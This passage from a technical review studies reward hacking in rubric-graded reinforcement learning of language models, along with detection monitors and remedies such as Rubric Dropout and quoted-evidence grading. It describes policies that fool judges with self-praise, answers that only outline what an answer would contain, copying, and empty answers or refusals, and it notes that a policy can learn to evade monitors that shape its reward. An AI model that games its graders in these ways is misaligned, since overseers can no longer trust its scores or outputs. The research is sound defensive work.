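$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell_t(o_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell_t(o_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $C_i$ is its rubric, $o_{ij}$ is an answer that the policy wrote with the rubric in context, and $\ell_t$ is the average log-probability per token at checkpoint $t$. If an answer averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.5, so each token is on average about 61% as probable without the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

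Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both rise for much of a run will correlate anyway. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, since the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other in all four runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped closing and the panel's score stopped rising partway through, while the training reward kept rising.

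Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the gap as a stopping signal for medical policies of three sizes, all trained with GPT-4o-mini:

| Policy | Best checkpoint according to the panel | Checkpoint chosen by the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14B | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32B | step 400 | step 325 |

Stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The gap worked well as a stopping signal, but stopping late would have lowered the score only slightly in these runs.

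A decline in the policy's ability to use the rubric doesn't explain why the gap closed. When the researchers had the panel grade answers written with the rubric in view, average scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above what the policies achieved without it. Longer answers don't explain the result either, since length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

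The main limit is that the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel mostly preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. The method also requires access to the policy's probabilities for chosen text and a sample of 3,000 answers for each check. It uses little compute and can supplement a reference judge, but it can't replace reading the answers.

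### An agent that reads the training log

A language model can also search the log for signs of exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests such an agent on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy exploited a planted bias. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not which part of the score came from the bias. It could open any step, count words and phrases, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses.

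The best version used the model Qwen3.5-plus and found exploitation in all six runs:

| Run and planted bias | Reference onset | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 |

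The errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, which has the least certain onset. General coding agents also found all six cases, but their errors totaled between 198 and 420 steps. A simpler monitor, which checked three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six. It judged each step separately, so it couldn't detect that a phrase had gone from rare to universal.

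The agent cost about $0.05 per run, which is cheap enough to use it at every check, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work. The agent read complete logs, including late steps where the trick was obvious, so its accuracy in dating the onset afterwards doesn't establish how soon it would raise an alarm in a live run. The test also can't measure the false-alarm rate, because all six runs contained exploitation. The agent sometimes misidentified the trick, describing the blessing phrases as padding with commentary about the answer.

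The agent's successful searches suggest a method that people can use too. It compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, measured how common that feature was at several steps, and then examined the steps where the feature began to spread. In the run with particular words, an exploratory version using a different model looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints. It noticed the problem but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

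### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues introduced Rubric Dropout in August 2026 as a way to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met, and $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps it this time. Both $s_k$ and $m_k$ are otherwise 0. All rollouts for a prompt use the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls. It takes about one line of code.

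Dropout adds noise without correcting any of the judge's errors. On average, it doesn't change which answers have an advantage, at least before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead the group's average by 6 points, one through a single criterion and the other through six criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both keep an average lead of 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the first answer and 1.2 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce a trick aimed at one criterion less steadily than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

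The table gives the reference judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600, on the HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA tests:

| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
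| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gain is 7 points, for the 8B policy in science. Dropout also reduced the share of criteria falsely credited to that policy from 37% to 30%. The training reward hardly changed, so dropout did not simply slow learning.

Dropout reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The 8B science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak therefore gives a much better policy than letting the dropout run continue to step 600.

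The medical gains are also less certain than the science gains. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of the settings in the table, the 4B medical run with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2, but the other averaged 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. With that much variation between runs, differences of 1 to 3 points could be chance. They also tested dropout rates from 20% to 60%. The 50% rate did best and the 60% rate did slightly worse than no dropout, but these differences could be chance too.

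#### Block Dropout

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. In one medical rubric, three criteria concern the age after which a common elbow injury becomes rare in children. If each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same sentence. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and keeps or removes each group whole, so the requirement disappears half the time.

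Block Dropout raised the reference score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout at the same rate, across the six combinations of field and policy size. The 2.8-point gain comes from the repeated medical setting, where ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs. Still, Block Dropout scored higher in all three science comparisons, and the only extra step it requires is grouping the criteria once.

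Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most. The resulting policy averaged 27.0 in medicine, below the ordinary run's 28.2. The policy may be learning to exploit those criteria, though this result also comes from a single run.

Dropout adds almost no overhead, so it is a reasonable default for rubrics with many criteria. It is least suitable for short rubrics or those with one essential safety criterion, because dropout would remove that criterion from half the updates. The developer could exempt that criterion from dropout, an option that Yang and colleagues mention but did not test.

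### Requiring quoted evidence

Some policies learn to claim they have met the criteria. In one science run, Wang and colleagues asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The answer listed what a derivation would contain and said it was at least 7,000 words long and "meets the rubric criteria". The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks.

By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion. A program removed credit if the quotation was missing from the answer, was only a heading, or merely asked for content without supplying it. The average score fell in two stages:

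| Grading | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| New instructions to the judge | 0.422 |
| New instructions and program check of quotations | 0.404 |

Nearly all the change came from the judge's new instructions. This makes sense, because a program can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the answer but not that it supports the criterion, so a false claim quoted from the answer would still pass the check.

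Wang and colleagues used this method to re-score answers, not as a training reward. In training, it would probably also remove the reward for empty claims, but a policy might then learn to write sentences that look like evidence. If quotations add 300 tokens per answer to the judge's output, the 1.23 million calls in the earlier cost example would cost about $220 more with GPT-4o-mini and $5,500 more with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cheaper option is to require quotations only for a sample of answers at each check, and change the training prompt if those scores diverge from the training scores.

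### Removing tricks from the starting examples

The claims in that run probably began before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on answers from a larger model, which they had shown the rubric and told to maximise the score. Some of those answers may have contained claims about their own high quality, which reinforcement learning then made more common.

In another run, the larger model was told only to write a complete answer. The policy learned a different trick, giving instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that one should "provide a quantitative example" and discuss performance, and it earned 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered the average score in that run from 0.677 to 0.362, so cleaning up the instructions to the larger model was evidently not enough to prevent exploitation.

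*OPD Before RL* instead uses on-policy distillation. The policy writes its own answers, and at each token the larger model, which sees the rubric, gives its probabilities for the next token. The policy learns to match these probabilities and never copies a complete answer. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the phrase search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.894 to just 0.889.

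That comparison favours distillation somewhat, because answers without the listed phrases kept their original scores, even if they were inflated by a trick the search didn't cover. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini applied evidence rules to every held-out science answer. The distilled policies still scored higher, but by a smaller margin (0.735 against 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter policy, and 0.829 against 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one). Distillation also requires a stronger model that can supply token probabilities, and computing time to run it.

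### Criteria against known tricks

A more direct remedy is to add a criterion that the trick will fail. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and saw it add sentences such as "all instructions are followed". They added two questions to every rubric:

- Is the answer clean, without odd additions such as a long evaluation of itself?
- Is the answer complete, so that its last sentence isn't cut off?

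They report that these criteria solved the problem, and that strange or overlong answers returned when the criteria were removed. They base this on reading the answers and give no counts. The result may also depend on their reward, which was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, one sentence of self-praise could reduce an answer's reward from 1 to 0. In a weighted sum, the same sentence would lose only the weight of one criterion, and might still raise the total if it led the judge to give false credit on several others. A developer who uses a weighted sum should therefore consider giving zero reward to any answer that fails one of these criteria.

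Criteria like these take little compute to grade but only cover tricks that someone has already noticed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to find new ones during training. A language model reads groups of answers labelled as higher or lower scoring and looks for serious flaws that only the higher-scoring answers have. It turns each flaw into a penalty that a judge can check on a single answer. Its instructions allow it to return an empty list, which matters because a model told to find flaws might otherwise penalise good writing.

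This is a form of monitor-based intervention, in which a monitor's output changes the reward. The log-reading agent could be used similarly, though its developers tested only detection. Once a monitor affects the reward, the policy can learn to evade it, so the developer needs another monitor that does not influence training. Having a person approve each new penalty is also safer, since a bad one would change the reward for every later step.

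### Program checks and length penalties

A program is the better grader for anything it can measure exactly, such as length, format or whether a quotation appears in a source. *Read Before You Use* (2026) combines a judge's score for correctness, from 0 to 1, with a program's penalty for long answers:

$$\text{penalty} = -\frac{1}{2}\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ L-2G)}{2G}\right)$$

$L$ is the number of words in the policy's answer and $G$ the number in the reference answer. With a 50-word reference, an answer of up to 100 words has no penalty, one of 150 words loses 0.25, and one of 200 words or more loses 0.5. Tying the limit to the reference answer avoids penalizing long answers to questions that need them, but this only works if the reference is a sensible length.

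Penalties for short answers are riskier. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model for transcribing documents, warns that such a penalty can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. The model's developers instead multiply the scores for content by a factor that falls when the output is much too short or too long. If half a page scores 0.5 for content and the factor is also 0.5, the reward is 0.25. An empty output scores 0 for content, so its reward is 0 whatever the factor is.

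Programmatic checks can also be exploited, because a program can confirm that an answer has three bullet points but not that they are relevant. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier systems that added a judge or reward model to check whether the answer followed the intent of the instruction. The extra model takes memory and computing time, but a developer who already uses a judge can add this check to the existing judge call.

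### Stronger judges and several judges

Using a stronger judge is the best-supported remedy for false credit. As the exploitation curves showed, GPT-OSS-120B gave far less false credit than GPT-4o-mini, and the share didn't grow during training. The main drawback is cost. In the earlier example, a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 22 times as much as one with GPT-4o-mini.

Fine-tuning can also improve a judge. He et al. fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on roughly 19,000 prompts with experts' verdicts on each criterion. This raised its agreement with human graders from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's. In their experiments, the policy exploited the original judge but found the fine-tuned one harder to exploit.

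Using several judges is less clearly worth the money. A developer could give credit only when two judges both pass a criterion, but this can't remove errors the judges share. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared model judges with medical experts, requiring all three frontier models to agree gave a macro-F1 of 80.5, no better than the best single model's 80.9. Several judges might still be harder to exploit than one, even if they are no more accurate on ordinary answers. Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that groups of learned reward models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. A second judge from another developer is probably more useful as the reference judge, which grades far fewer answers.

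### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty takes little compute, but the evidence that it prevents exploitation is weak. Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not prevent exploitation of the non-reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues tested. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty in all four of their main runs, and exploitation still increased in the two with GPT-4o-mini.

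This is expected from a penalty that measures only how far the policy has moved. If the trick is one stock sentence, the policy can learn it without moving far, while learning many medical facts may require a larger change. A strong penalty could therefore block more of the improvement than of the exploitation. It can still keep training stable, but the developer shouldn't count on it to stop the policy from exploiting a weak judge.

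### When a remedy creates a new shortcut

Penalizing one exploit can encourage a worse one. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes policies that answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward that depends on whether the passages support the answer. Copied sentences are usually supported, so the policies learned to copy. A policy trained with a penalty for copying did so less, but 67.4% of its output was vacuous and it declined to answer 64.5% of questions, while still earning a reward of 92.0.

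A KL penalty had a similar side effect. Copying stayed at the original model's level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals increased. In both cases, the reward had no term for answering the question, so saying little was a safe way to avoid unsupported claims.

The reward for these policies checked whether passages supported their sentences, which is much narrower than grading with a full rubric. A judge that also graded completeness would probably have penalised the empty answers. But a policy could still learn to give empty answers under a rubric whose new penalties outweigh its criteria for content. Before adding a penalty, the developer can score a refusal, an empty answer and a very short answer with the new reward. If any of them scores higher than an ordinary honest attempt, the penalty needs changing.

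The difficulty arises partly because GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the original models, training would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences that it affected, 75.5% of the well-grounded ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. The paper's method credits individual sentences that the policy wrote itself, which addresses the problem more directly than penalizing the whole answer.

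### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while the reference score falls | False credit from the training judge | Read answers on which the two judges disagree | Return to the best checkpoint, then use a stronger judge |
| Both scores jump suddenly | Real progress, or a weakness that both judges share | Read 20 answers and consult an expert or an unrelated judge | If it is a trick, return to a checkpoint before the jump and change the judge or its instructions |
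| Both scores fall | Unstable training, or a change in the judges | Re-score the anchor set | Correct the training settings, or restore the old judge |
| Answers lengthen while the reference score stays flat | A rubric that rewards extra content | Compare old and new answers without the rubric | Add fault criteria and a length penalty |
| Many groups have full marks for every answer | Easy prompts, or claims that fool the judge | Have the reference judge grade those groups | Replace the prompts, or require quoted evidence |
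| Answers praise themselves or describe an answer without giving one | A judge that accepts claims, or tricks in the fine-tuning examples | Search for typical phrases and regrade | Add a criterion that can veto the reward, and clean the examples |
| The same headings and openings appear on every prompt | Generic criteria that many rubrics share | Plot entropy and count repeated phrases | Use Rubric Dropout or Block Dropout, or rewrite the criteria |
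| Answers shrink and refusals increase | A penalty that is too strong | Score an empty answer and a refusal | Weaken the penalty, or reward content alongside it |
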